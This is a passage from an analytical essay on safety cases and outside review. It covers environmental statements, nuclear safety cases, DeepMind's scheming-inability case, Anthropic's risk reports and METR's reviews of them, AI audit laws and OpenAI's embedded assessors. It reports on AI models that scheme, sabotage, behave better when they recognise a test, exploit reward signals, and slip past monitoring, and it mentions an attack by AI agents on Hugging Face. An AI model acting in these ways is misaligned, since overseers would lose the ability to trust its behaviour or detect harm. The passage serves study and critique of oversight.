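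The Council thought that agencies might sometimes write longer statements out of worry about lawsuits, but it also listed the complexity of the project, differences between agencies and the needs of several agencies working together. It did not measure how much each contributed. The Supreme Court was less cautious in its 2025 decision in *Seven County Infrastructure Coalition v. Eagle County*, a case about a proposed railway in Utah. According to the ABA Journal, the environmental review ran to 3,600 pages, and an appeals court still found it deficient. The Supreme Court reversed that decision 8–0. As SCOTUSblog reports, Justice Brett Kavanaugh wrote that demanding courts had caused "litigation-averse agencies" to take ever more time and prepare even longer statements.

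Kavanaugh was explaining why judges should defer to agencies, not reporting a study of what makes statements long. But his explanation of their length matches the author's calculation. Each time a court rejects a statement for omitting a topic, other agencies have reason to think an extra section might save them from a lawsuit. The railway case also shows that length is unreliable protection, since 3,600 pages did not satisfy the appeals court. An agency could conclude from that case either that it should write less or that it should write even more.

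If fear of the courts makes statements longer, the ruling should make them shorter, but that might not save time. The Harvard Environmental and Energy Law Program (2025) warns that agencies that use the ruling to justify much briefer reviews, with less public comment, may face more lawsuits and other opposition, which could make the process take longer than before.

Congress had already tried a more direct approach, writing the limits of 150 and 300 pages into law in the Fiscal Responsibility Act of 2023. *NEPA by the Numbers* (Zapatka and Landau, 2026) compares statements about energy projects from before and after the change. It counts every 500 words of the main text as a page, so its figures are not comparable with the Council's.

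| Statements about energy projects | Before the 2023 law | After it |
|---|---|---|
| Average length | 317 pages | 269 pages |
| Median length | 260 pages | 212 pages |

Both figures fell by 48 pages. After the law, 32% of the statements were within 150 pages, another 33% were within 300, and 35% exceeded both limits. Zapatka and Landau call the fall real but modest, and point out that it is only a correlation. Statements can take years to finish, so many of those finished after the law probably come from projects that began before it.

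Agencies may have moved some of the missing 48 pages into appendices, which the legal limits don't cover and Zapatka and Landau didn't count. At least one agency forbids substantive analysis in appendices because it would circumvent the page limits. Its regulation, reproduced by CustomsMobile, also specifies one-inch margins and 12-point type, presumably to stop anyone from fitting more words on a page. These rules show that officials expected people to look for ways around the limits, but not how many did. Zapatka and Landau also didn't examine whether the shorter statements were better or worse, so we can't tell from the lower page count whether readers gained anything.

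There is much less evidence about nuclear safety cases. Fingleton writes that the safety cases, environmental assessments and planning applications for nuclear projects often produce documentation in the "tens of thousands of pages". We can't tell from this how long any single safety case is, and he gives no page counts over time to show that safety cases have grown. He relied heavily on submissions that he does not cite individually, to protect the people who sent them, and the government had asked him for radical reforms that would speed up construction without compromising safety. But his account agrees with Haddon-Cave's, which had no such purpose and came from a different industry sixteen years earlier. Even if Fingleton's figure is very rough, it is large enough to matter. At 10 pages an hour, one reader would need 2,000 hours, or about a working year, to read 20,000 pages.

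### A record and a defence

Safety cases are long partly because nuclear power stations are complicated, and a short account would leave out details that somebody will need. A station may operate for decades, and long after its designers have retired, an engineer may want to know why they accepted a particular weld or how hot a pipe was supposed to get. Investigators need the same details, including test results, after an accident.

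This is a good reason to keep a long record. Nobody reads a record from beginning to end. The engineer just looks up the weld, so 50,000 pages do little harm if she can find the right one and trust what is on it. But the person who decides whether to accept the safety argument needs to follow all of it, and each extra page makes that harder.

An author who writes for a critic instead of a user produces a defence, which can look just like a record. A page belongs in the record if somebody could use it to operate, repair or change the system, and the author would keep it even if no regulator asked to see it. A record also includes the tests that went badly. A long document that contains only successful tests and answers to possible objections is probably a defence, however technical it looks.

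Like Lord Cullen, several reformers have proposed separating the argument from the record. Haddon-Cave recommended a single, concise "Risk Case" for each type of military aircraft or equipment, supported by a single risk register. Fingleton wants operators and regulators to shorten safety cases and turn them back into documents that operators use to run their plants. The UK government has accepted all 47 of his taskforce's recommendations in principle.

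Separating the argument from the record can make a flaw in the record harder to find. Suppose an author divides the 4,000-page case into a 200-page argument and a 3,800-page record. The reviewer can read the whole argument in 20 hours, with a 70% chance of noticing a flaw in it. That leaves 60 of her 80 hours, enough for 600 pages of the record. If she chose those pages at random, she would find a flaw in the record only 11% of the time, down from 14% before the split. She should do better than that, because she will know from the argument which calculations it depends on and can look those up. But she may have no reason to turn to a flawed page that the argument never refers to.

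Separating the short argument from the record also makes it easy for an author to hide something. The record could become another appendix, full of inconvenient facts that the argument never mentions. A short argument is an improvement only if the author has to include the most serious doubts in it, and a page limit alone doesn't ensure that.

### When a page costs almost nothing

All these calculations assume that writing takes time, but language models can draft 20 pages of fluent technical prose in minutes. Both industries are interested in using AI. Fingleton wants safety experts in the nuclear sector to make the most of it. In the United States, a government laboratory's project called PermitAI aims to speed up federal permits with AI, and it assembled the collection that includes the statements Zapatka and Landau studied. Neither proposal is a plan to produce longer documents, and a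 company could equally well use a language model to shorten its safety case. But the author's calculation suggests that using one to add pages will be more tempting.

Suppose a program drafts each new section and the author only reads it, at the same 10 pages an hour as the reviewer. A 20-page section now takes him 2 hours, or a quarter of a day, instead of 2 days, so it is worth adding if it cuts the chance of a query by more than 0.25/60, or about 0.4 percentage points. If the benefit of each further section declines as before, he stops after 24 sections instead of four, and the case grows by 480 pages instead of 80. The reviewer needs 48 of her 80 hours to read the additions. If the author doesn't check the drafts, he has almost no reason to stop adding sections.

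Drafting with language models would also make the length of a report less informative. The thud factor was always a poor guide to safety, but when people had to write every page, readers could at least infer from a thick report that somebody had spent months working on the system. They can't infer that if a language model wrote it. An author who merely approves a draft is also less likely to notice gaps in their own reasoning, and may end up defending a document that nobody in the company has thought through.

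The reviewer could use a program too. Suppose it can read 4,000 pages overnight but detects the flaw only 50% of the time. She does better by reading the 400-page case herself. But her chance of finding the flaw falls as the case gets longer, and if she reads pages at random, the program does better beyond 1,120 pages. In the 4,000-page case, its chance is 50% and hers is 14%. The program could also compare page 300 with page 2,900, the kind of check that a team of people would probably miss.

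Length would still cause trouble. If the program wrongly raises an alarm on 1% of sound pages, the 4,000-page case produces about 40 false alarms, and the 400-page case about four. At an hour each, the false alarms in the longer case would take up half of the reviewer's time. She might start to dismiss alarms quickly, including the one that pointed to a real problem.

A program that gives the case a score could create a worse incentive. Many people take a thorough-looking document as a sign of care, and a program trained on their judgements could do the same. The models in Wen and colleagues' experiment learned to exploit rewards of this kind. If a scoring program gave higher marks to longer cases with the same content, authors would have a direct reason to add pages, even if they expected no queries. Before relying on such a program, a regulator could test it on two versions of the same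 safety case, one of them padded.

Authors could also get the program, or one much like it, and run their drafts through it before submitting them. This would help if they used it to find and fix real flaws. But they could also keep adding and rewording sections until the program flagged no more problems, and the reviewer would not know how many tries that had taken.

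## Do published safety arguments for AI models show the same pull?

AI developers have begun to publish arguments that their models are safe enough to use, and outside reviewers have answered several of them in public. This makes them easier to study than most industrial safety cases, which companies keep confidential. But an author has reason to aim for acceptance only if something depends on it. If the school had switched on its new gate in August and the governors had read the safety case in October, with no power to switch the gate off, the installer would have had much less reason to write for them, though he might still have wanted their good opinion to help win his next contract. To judge whether a published argument shows the same pull, we therefore need to know what the developer stood to lose if a reviewer disagreed.

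### Google DeepMind's case for Gemini 2.5 Pro

In May 2025 Mary Phuong and colleagues at Google DeepMind published a safety case about scheming, which is when an AI model covertly pursues aims its developers never intended. They argued that even if Gemini 2.5 Pro had such aims, it could not cause severe harm by scheming. They claimed that a model would need both the stealth of a highly skilled human and "situational awareness", an understanding of what it is and of the setting it operates in. They used tests to argue that Gemini lacked at least one of these abilities.

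Stephen Barrett and colleagues (2026) reviewed this argument in *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case*. Six reviewers each spent about a day a week on it for three months, roughly four person-months in all. They tried to show that the system was not safe to deploy, because they thought this would counter the authors' own bias. DeepMind explained what it meant by the main claim before the work began and could comment on a draft near the end, but otherwise took little part.

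The reviewers found the main claim unclear. In DeepMind's diagram, the claim is that the model "could not cause severe harm". Taken literally, this includes harm from people who misuse the model, which the case does not cover. The case also never defines severe harm, so the reviewers had to choose their own threshold: more than $1 billion in losses, more than 100 deaths, or thousands of casualties. They also could not tell who would use the model. "Internal deployment" could mean a few teams at DeepMind or the whole of Google, with about 185,000 employees and products such as Android and Search. The difference matters because a bad change to Android could reach billions of phones.

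DeepMind gave little support for a key premise, that people working under a company's normal oversight cannot cause severe harm. It used this premise to argue that a model would need exceptional stealth to cause such harm. It labelled its evidence "threat modelling and examples", but the reviewers found only a short paragraph comparing the model with human employees. They offered two counterexamples. In July 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows computers, at an estimated cost of $2 billion or more in Britain alone. In August 2012 a faulty software release at the trading firm Knight Capital sent out more than four million orders in 45 minutes and lost over $460 million.

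These examples weaken the premise less than they seem to. Knight Capital's loss was less than half the reviewers' own threshold for severe harm, and both incidents were accidents. DeepMind could defend the premise by limiting it to deliberate sabotage, but it would then need evidence about sabotage, and a comparison with employees provides little.

Barrett and colleagues weighed the test results by asking how much more likely those results would be if a claim were true than if it were false. They found moderate support for the narrow claim that Gemini did not reliably show the two abilities on DeepMind's own tasks. They found only weak support for the claim that matters for deployment, that the model lacks these abilities in real use. The padded-post tests on the school gate had the same limitation.

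The reviewers also listed many departures from the rules of the Claims, Arguments, Evidence notation. Some were substantive, such as undefined terms. Others concerned the diagram, such as wrongly attached evidence and a step that joined two claims with "or". An author could redraw the diagram in a day without learning anything about Gemini or making it safer. Robin Bloomfield, who worked on the review's methodology, also helped to develop the framework it applied, so part of this list may reflect one school's preferred conventions. If a developer knew that a decision depended on such a review, the diagram would be the easiest thing to improve.

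It is doubtful that any decision depended on this safety case passing review. DeepMind's published summary of Gemini 2.5 Pro cites the case, but its later safety framework calls its approach to misalignment exploratory. The reviewers could not tell whether the case had influenced the release, and they listed 14 purposes it might have served, from supporting the release decision to heading off regulation. Their review appeared almost a year after the case, which claimed to cover successor models for only four months, so it came too late to stop any release the case covered.

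The case doesn't read as if it was written just to pass review, either. Phuong and colleagues released their tests for others to run and listed objections to their own argument, which an author looking for easy approval would hardly have done. Barrett and colleagues complained that DeepMind had not said how large the remaining risks were or why they were acceptable. The vagueness about severe harm might suit a defensive author, since a vague claim is hard to disprove, but it is equally typical of an early research paper. The reviewers judged the case by the standard for a deployment decision and thought its gaps reflected the state of the whole field.

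### Anthropic's risk reports

Anthropic publishes risk reports in which it assesses how large the catastrophic risks from its models are and argues that they are acceptable. The reports resemble safety cases in that they make explicit claims and give evidence for each. METR has reviewed several of them. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) describes METR as a nonprofit that evaluates frontier AI models. Some of the reviews concern sabotage, meaning actions a model takes on its own that contribute to a later catastrophe. Others concern the risk that models will automate research and so speed up the development of dangerous technology, including AI.

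| Anthropic's document | METR's review | Timing of the review | METR's view of the conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pilot report on sabotage by Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 | October 2025 | After release | Agreed that the risk was low |
| Report on sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6 | March 2026 | After weeks of public use | Agreed that the risk was very low but not negligible |
| February 2026 report, section on automated research | May 2026 | After months of public use | Agreed that the risk was very low, but only because of outside evidence |
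| August 2026 report, section on automated research | November 2026 | Nearly four months after the date covered | Agreed that the risk was low, but thought the models had plausibly crossed a warning threshold |

METR could not have stopped a release in any of these cases. Anthropic had a general right to veto publication of the March and May 2026 reviews. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), which covers another part of the August report, describes the same right over its own publication. Anthropic never used the veto, and METR says the company's comments did not change its conclusions. A favourable review was worth having for Anthropic's reputation, but that is a much weaker reward than permission to operate.

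### What METR's questions changed

Anthropic (2025) finished the main draft of the pilot report on 20 August and then edited it in response to the reviews. The clearest gain came from a question about training. Claude models can write out their reasoning before they answer, and Anthropic relied partly on that reasoning to check for hidden motives. If training has rewarded or penalised what a model writes there, the reasoning is less reliable for this purpose. Anthropic first indicated that it had applied negligible pressure of this kind. According to METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), the company checked again when METR asked for details, found that the pressure might not have been negligible, and revised parts of the report. Anthropic also suggested steps towards avoiding such pressure in future models. The question produced insight because Anthropic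 had been wrong about its own model and the correction could affect how it trained the next one.

Other changes are harder to interpret. An earlier draft of METR's review contained 6 significant and 17 minor objections, and the final version contained 3 and 9. Some in the final version were new, so Anthropic must have answered more of the original objections than the difference suggests. But an author can get rid of an objection by running a better test, explaining the reasoning, or deleting the sentence that provoked it. The count falls by one in each case, so it is another proxy.

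METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) gives a fuller record of what happened with Opus 4.6. METR sent Anthropic its draft review on 25 February, and Anthropic sent back a revised report six days later. METR then dropped two significant and six minor objections. In most of these, METR had asked Anthropic to make its reasoning clearer, for instance by specifying which abilities a model would need to carry out sabotage.

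The main remaining objections called for new experiments. METR still wanted Anthropic to investigate how often the model recognised that it was being tested, since good behaviour in an obvious test may not carry over to ordinary use. It also thought the report offered very little evidence for an upper limit on what the model could do without human help. This pattern fits authors who improve whatever they can on paper, but it also fits sincere authors who had only six days to work.

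The same correspondence shows that candour can make a reviewer trust a report less. Anthropic told METR that one of its experiments had methodological problems and had probably overstated a worrying ability. METR became slightly less worried about that ability, but it also became slightly more inclined to think that other experiments in the report contained undetected mistakes, a reaction Anthropic would have avoided by keeping quiet.

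### Sixteen answers to a survey

The closest evidence of a pull towards acceptance comes from a staff survey. By early 2026, Anthropic's models scored so well on most of its autonomy tests that the tests were no longer very informative. To judge whether Opus 4.6 could automate research, the company relied mainly on the opinions of 16 employees. It asked them whether the model could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to the tools around it. Anthropic reported that none of them thought it could.

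Five of them had initially answered differently, with three saying it was likely and two saying it was already possible. Anthropic contacted those five and then counted all of them as saying no. In its March review, METR accepted that all five had changed their answers. It learned only during its next review that one of them had never directly answered the question. METR (2026) listed this miscount as a significant issue and expected Anthropic to correct it.

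The wording of the survey may also have encouraged reassuring answers. METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) points out that a heading above the crucial question referred to capabilities "that we don't expect to see". The lowest available answer was "<50%", so the result would have been the same whether all 16 employees privately put the chance at 40% or at 1%.

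The survey began with a statement to employees that it was one of the main inputs for deciding whether the model had reached ASL-4, a level in Anthropic's safety policy that calls for stricter safeguards. METR's acceptance did not determine whether the model was released, but acceptance inside the company affected how it treated the model. Following up only the alarming answers is like rechecking an engineering calculation only when the engineer dislikes the figure. Some of the other 11 employees might also have misread the question, in a way that made their answers less alarming.

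There are more charitable explanations. Anthropic said that the five had been thinking of a different or easier threshold, or had become more pessimistic about the model on reflection, and this is probably true of some of them. METR saw summaries of the conversations and found no reason to think that anyone had applied strong pressure. Anthropic had also disclosed the five original answers in its system card, the document in which a developer describes a model's abilities and test results. A company that had run out of informative tests might have turned to a survey and written it carelessly, without wanting any particular result.

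METR would nonetheless probably have disagreed with the report's conclusion if it had relied only on the evidence in the report. It agreed because of its own tests and because Opus 4.6 had been in public use for months without credible reports that it was automating any dangerous field of research.

### Release first, review afterwards

Public use had helped Anthropic's argument in March as well. METR (2026) would have been less confident that Opus 4.6 posed very little risk if people had not already been using it for weeks without major incidents or dramatic new demonstrations of its abilities. Anthropic released the model before the review was finished, which made it easier for METR to agree that the model was safe.

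The absence of incidents is weak evidence about rare catastrophes. A model with a 1% chance per year of causing one would get through five weeks without doing so about 99.9% of the time, almost as often as a perfectly safe model. The lack of surprising demonstrations is better evidence about what the model can do. If the model could do a researcher's job, one of its many users would probably have noticed and would have had good reason to announce it. But a reviewer deciding before release has neither kind of evidence, so METR's agreement after release doesn't show that the same argument would have been good enough beforehand.

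The August 2026 report brought a sharper disagreement. In *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the models of 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed an early warning threshold. The contents list of Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) shows that the company had updated its thresholds for automated AI research and for new biological and chemical weapons since the previous report.

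The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes the change to the weapons threshold. It used to cover AI that could "significantly help" people trying to build such weapons, and now covers AI that can "functionally substitute" for scarce human expertise. Anthropic says its models may give relevant groups significant help but do not meet the new threshold. It would have been much harder to argue that they did not meet the old one.

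Narrowing a claim is a standard way to make it easier to defend. It can also improve the claim, because "significantly help" is vague enough to include the help a good textbook gives. Anthropic announced the changes in the report, so readers could compare the old and new wording. This is evidence that the company wasn't hiding the changes, but it doesn't show whether it moved the threshold because the old one was poorly defined or because its models were about to cross it.

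### Length and redaction

The August report has 186 pages, according to *Anthropic Risk Report* by the blogger thezvi. The Opus 4.6 system card has at least 145, since METR's review of that model cites page 145. METR's reviews are much shorter, with 22 pages on the pilot report and 25 on the first version of the Opus 4.6 report. These are different kinds of document, and these few figures can't show whether risk reports are getting longer.

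Even a clear upward trend in length would be weak evidence about motive. The pilot report covered only sabotage, whereas the August report covers misalignment, automated research, and chemical and biological weapons. Its misalignment section runs from page 17 to at least page 83. Reports also grow because reviewers ask for additions. When METR objected that Anthropic had not spelled out its reasoning, the natural response was to write more, which may have made the result both longer and easier to check. At 10 pages an hour, a reviewer with 80 hours could read the whole August report in less than 19.

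A bigger obstacle for outsiders is that they can't read much of the evidence. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative for its conclusions about risk. Anthropic said it did this to withhold confidential information that could help other developers move faster. METR could still publish its main conclusions and describe in general terms what was missing, but readers have to trust its judgement about much of the evidence.

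Some of what Anthropic published counts against the idea that it writes only to reassure. thezvi was sceptical of the reports at first but changed his mind because they revealed alarming facts that the company did not have to disclose. His view assumes that Anthropic is not silently leaving out the worst. Anthropic has also issued corrections that weaken its own argument, which a company interested only in approval would not have done. Three days after publishing its *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) on Claude Mythos Preview, it clarified that its staff had tried to defeat one key component of its monitoring system, not the whole system.

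Someone other than the developer can write the safety argument. In its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), METR assessed the risks from AI agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, and wrote the report itself. The companies took part but had no argument of their own to get through review.

### The dispute over safety cases for AI

Critics who think safety cases for AI models have gone wrong disagree about why. Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, blame the timing, arguing that AI developers mostly use safety cases to justify a finished model at release. An aero-engine is safe because its engineers made careful decisions throughout development, and tests such as firing birds at it are only one part of the argument for its safety. A developer who tests a finished model, finds nothing wrong and declares it safe has left out most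 of that work. The result may be paper safety, a document that rubber-stamps a decision. Feakins and colleagues want developers to identify hazards from the start, remove or reduce each one, and make somebody responsible for accepting the remaining risk.

Both companies' documents partly fit this description. Barrett and colleagues similarly complained that DeepMind relied on tests of the model and offered no evidence about how the company had built it or managed the risks. However, METR's question about training pressure shows that a review of a finished model can influence the next model. Feakins and colleagues also accept that developers of AI safety cases are not trying to produce rubber stamps, and that many of the quantitative methods used in other industries may not work on AI. Unlike an engineer deciding how thick to make a turbine blade, an AI developer can't directly choose which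 abilities will emerge from training, so even a safety case begun on the first day would have to rely heavily on tests at the end.

According to Feakins and colleagues, the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt thinks safety cases have bad "epistemic effects" on developers, who should concentrate on collecting evidence instead. They treat this as a version of their own criticism, that developers start writing safety cases too late, but the two problems call for different remedies. Starting earlier would fix the lateness, but if arguing for a conclusion makes people worse at weighing the evidence, it would also give that harm longer to build up.

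Other critics, Dillon Bowen and his colleagues, say that once a developer has made one compelling case, "testing can stop". Feakins and colleagues call this a straw man, because the Ministry of Defence expects a project to keep reassessing safety until it retires the equipment. Feakins and colleagues read the rules more accurately, but the Nimrod project team shows that people can stop looking for problems even when the rules require it.

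Buck Shlegeris, another AI safety researcher, doubts the analogy with other industries, with good reason. Car makers can follow an established safety standard, and Feakins and colleagues acknowledge that frontier AI has nothing comparable yet. One of METR's main concerns about Opus 4.6 was also that the model might do something like recognise a test and behave better because of it, which a brake cannot do. But if experience with aircraft and oil platforms is a poor guide to AI, the failure of the Nimrod safety case is also weaker evidence that AI developers will fail in the same way.

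Buhl and colleagues defend safety cases partly because other industries use them, but also because they put the burden of proof on the developer. The UK AI Security Institute, a government research body, made safety cases one of its research topics in 2024. Its researchers have since published outline cases, including one for arguing that a model lacks dangerous hacking abilities. No release depends on an outline, so its writers have little to gain by making it look complete. Developers can use it to see which evidence they would still need.

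DeepMind's case offers some practical support for this defence. Phuong and colleagues stated that severe harm would require exceptional stealth, so six outsiders with little help from the company could find that premise and look for counterexamples. They could not have done this with only a list of test scores and an assurance that the model was safe. But this helped the reviewers, whereas Greenblatt's objection concerns what happens to the authors.

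Anthropic's mistake about training pressure could support either side. Anthropic did not notice the mistake while writing the report and found it only when METR asked for more evidence, which Greenblatt thinks developers should concentrate on. But METR chose its questions by working out which assumptions Anthropic's argument depended on, and knowing what to ask would have been harder without a written argument.

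## What does an AI developer gain by passing outside review?

METR could not have blocked the release of any model it reviewed for Anthropic, so the company gained little from METR's agreement beyond a good reputation. Outside review is now starting to bring other benefits. In 2026 Illinois and California passed laws on audits of AI developers, leading AI companies signed an accord at the White House that includes outside assessments, and Anthropic and OpenAI promised to let independent evaluators work inside their companies. Under these arrangements, a developer still doesn't need an outsider's acceptance before it releases a model, whereas the operator of a new oil platform needs HSE's before starting production. But a good review may help the developer avoid fines, defend itself in court and satisfy politicians.

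| Arrangement | What the developer writes | Who reviews, and who chooses them | After a good review | After a bad review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU Code of Practice | A report on each of its most capable models | The EU's AI Office, which the developer cannot choose | Sales continue | Questions, fines or an order to withdraw the model |
| Illinois SB 315 | A safety framework and transparency reports | An independent auditor that the developer hires | A published finding of substantial compliance | A published list of failings, with a copy for the attorney general |
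| California SB 813 and AB 1405 | Whatever safety controls state law requires | A registered auditor, if the developer decides to hire one | A possible advantage in a lawsuit | Failings on record for courts and investors |
| White House accord | Its internal safety controls | Outside assessors, whom OpenAI chose for itself | Political goodwill | No legal penalty |
| Embedded evaluators | Its own safety cases, tests and records | Research organisations that the developer invites | A better reputation | Bad publicity |

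### Legal duties in Europe and Illinois

The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI is a voluntary way for developers to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. A company that signs it must send a model report to the AI Office, part of the European Commission, before putting one of its most capable models on the European market. In the report, the company must explain why the remaining risks are acceptable and under what foreseeable conditions that reasoning would fail. It usually also has to bring in independent evaluators, whom it chooses itself. The company does not need the AI Office to approve the report, so it can sell the model as long as nobody objects. Since August 2026, the Commission has been able to fine developers up to 3% of their worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

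OpenAI, for example, wrote its *Frontier Governance Framework* for this kind of reader. The framework mostly covers models the company has released, and covers internal use only in some cases, where a model might get around human oversight. When it published the framework in May, OpenAI (2026) said that its separate Preparedness Framework remained the basis for managing the most serious risks and included internal practices beyond what the law required. If that is right, OpenAI follows Lord Cullen's order, satisfying itself first and then adapting the result for regulators. But a regulator can enforce only the legal minimum, so the extra practices depend on the company choosing to keep them.

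*Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026), by Levi, Ridgway and colleagues at the law firm Skadden, explains that the law will require some AI developers to undergo an outside audit every year, starting in January 2028. The requirement applies to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue whose models took more than 10²⁶ computing operations to train. The developer hires the auditor, who must have technical expertise in the safety of these models. The auditor reports whether the developer has "substantially complied" with the law, explains each deviation and recommends improvements.

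This is an audit of compliance and internal controls, and a developer could pass it with a dangerous model. The Act requires each developer to write its own framework, setting out which capabilities would make a model a catastrophic risk and what the developer would do about them, so a developer that promises less will find it easier to comply. But the developer must publish the framework and, within 30 days, any material change along with a justification. Readers could then spot a loosened threshold, as they could when Anthropic changed its thresholds in August.

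A developer can be fined for skipping the audit or failing to publish a required document, but the fines are small for companies of this size. A developer that only just meets the revenue threshold takes in about $1.4 million a day, more than the $1 million maximum fine for a first violation. Later violations can bring fines of up to $3 million each.

An unfavorable audit may do the developer more damage as evidence. Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must publish a redacted copy and send the report to the state's emergency management agency and attorney general, who alone can enforce the Act. An auditor who lists several serious deviations therefore gives the attorney general the outline of a case. Private citizens have no right to sue under the Act, according to LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026).

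According to WTOP News' *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks* (2026), TechNet, a coalition of technology executives, objected that the audit would require private firms to make "highly subjective determinations". That objection is also a reason to worry about who picks the auditor. If two competent auditors could reasonably disagree about "substantial" compliance, a developer gains by hiring the more lenient one.

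WTOP News reports that New York requires a single audit when a developer first becomes large enough to fall under its law, while the lawyers Levi and colleagues describe Illinois as the only state that requires an independent audit. On either account, only Illinois requires one every year. A developer that expects to hire an auditor again next year can offer that auditor more future business than a developer that needs only one audit.

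### A voluntary audit that may help in court

California's two laws, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed on 9 September 2026, regulate auditors but do not require developers to hire one. According to Mondaq's legal briefing *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors*, AB 1405 makes it illegal from January 2029 to sell audits of compliance with the state's AI rules without registering first. Auditors may not review their own earlier work or take on an audit if a financial or business interest would likely impair their objectivity. They also may not assign anyone who, in the previous 12 months, was responsible at the developer for the subject of the audit.

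SB 813 adds a higher, optional status for auditors who can show expertise in AI risks. The state calls them Independent Verification Organizations (IVOs) and will require them to report every year on their methods and on any funding that bears on their independence. The state must also set up procedures to suspend them or revoke their status.

The developer's reward comes if somebody sues it over harm from a model. Under SB 813, having had an audit is "relevant to, but not conclusive of," the lawsuit. Mondaq calls the exact meaning unclear but says courts may treat an audit as a mitigating factor. This resembles the due-diligence benefit that some supporters claim for safety cases in general, and it has the same weakness. The company can point to the audit even if the auditor never looked at the fault that hurt someone. A thorough audit might also find a fault that the company then fails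 to fix, which would be awkward to explain in court. A lawyer who thought only about litigation might therefore recommend a narrow audit.

AB 1405 limits this by requiring every audit report to describe the audit's limitations, the deficiencies the auditor found and the measures to correct them, so a court could see if an audit was narrow. CBS News' *California adopts new AI laws requiring independent audits, assessments* quotes Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who wrote the law, as saying that industry could not be left to "grade its own homework". Under these laws an outside auditor does the review, but the company can still decide which auditor to use and whether to be audited at all.

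California may soon go further. On 18 September Newsom ordered officials to consult experts on placing IVOs inside AI companies and having them verify developers' risk assessments. The recommendations were due by 16 November. If the state made either measure compulsory, IVO approval could become much more valuable to a developer than it is as part of a defence in a lawsuit.

### What OpenAI's assessors may see

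On 12 September Anthropic pledged to give independent evaluators employee-level access, and Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised to match it. On 29 September both companies and four others signed the White House accord. The Associated Press reported that it covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, but it is voluntary and nobody can enforce it in court. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that OpenAI announced its first four embedded assessors on 16 November and said that they supported its commitments under the accord.

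The announcement came soon after California sued OpenAI. The state's attorney general, Rob Bonta, claimed that an attack by OpenAI's agents on the AI company Hugging Face in July was one of 80 incidents showing a "loss of control". OpenAI therefore had to respond to a lawsuit as well as to anxious politicians, and a reassuring report from credible outsiders would help with both.

In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thezvi sets out the terms:

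- Apollo Research will have six people inside OpenAI for four months. They will examine whether models could secretly work against the company and whether its safeguards would notice.
- METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, the stage of training that rewards a model for doing well on tasks. It can set its own priorities within that run.
- Transluce will spend about six weeks examining the quality of OpenAI's alignment tests, with access to safety-case documents. It may not publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally.
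- Goodfire will study the inner workings of models during training, mainly to help OpenAI's own researchers improve them.

These are serious investigations by well-qualified organisations, and OpenAI had no legal duty to allow them, but the assessors have much less access than an employee would. In *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (Boise State Public Radio/NPR, 2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety group Nightingale, says that no assessor can read the company's internal messages and that only two seem free to talk to staff. OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for embedded assessments and that it expects to deepen the relationships. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) adds that OpenAI can often approve the individual members of the assessors' teams. The magazine's parent organisation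 has sued OpenAI, so it is not a neutral observer, but OpenAI itself acknowledged in a footnote that METR's work would cover less than METR had proposed.

The rules for Apollo's reports show more clearly what OpenAI can control. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, including evidence for Apollo's conclusions, but it may not ask for a removal just because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can publish what an employee tells it only if OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses, Apollo may say so and explain how the refusal limits the conclusions.

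That last right is valuable because a sceptical reader can draw conclusions from a refusal, as in the unravelling argument, but only if they know the refusal happened. Suppose an employee would have warned Apollo about a faulty monitor but never gets to speak to Apollo. Apollo then has no finding for OpenAI to confirm and no refusal to report.

thezvi also points out that none of the four assessments checks whether OpenAI keeps its own safety commitments. Illinois will require almost the reverse from 2028, with auditors who check compliance but need not test the models. A developer could do well in both kinds of review even if its promises were too weak for the models it was building.

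### The dismissals at OpenAI

About six weeks before the announcement, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers: Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. Korbak had been the company's main technical contact for METR's investigation of the Hugging Face attack. According to The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026), he wrote that OpenAI had told him he was dismissed for how he communicated with METR, but had given no details. "To be clear, talking to METR was my job," he wrote. Balesni wrote that the company had told him he was speaking too much to outside safety organisations. He also believed it was accusing him of leaking its intellectual property, which he denied.

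OpenAI disputes this account. In a statement of 9 October, quoted in ETV Bharat's *Parted Ways For 'Breach Of Trust'* (2026), its research leaders said an investigation had found that all three researchers broke clear policies on sensitive information. They said the breach of trust went beyond what the researchers had described, and that the decisions had nothing to do with raising safety concerns. Korbak doubts the reason he was given and believes OpenAI dismissed him for warning that it was losing its ability to monitor what its AI agents were thinking.

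An outsider cannot tell who is right, because OpenAI has not published details of what the three did. A company can have good reasons to dismiss people who mishandle secrets, even if they meant well. Engadget's *Fired OpenAI safety researchers dispute their dismissals in open letter* summarises the letter, in which the researchers said they had dealt with outside organisations in coordination with board members and senior executives. They also worried that their former colleagues were now afraid to speak.

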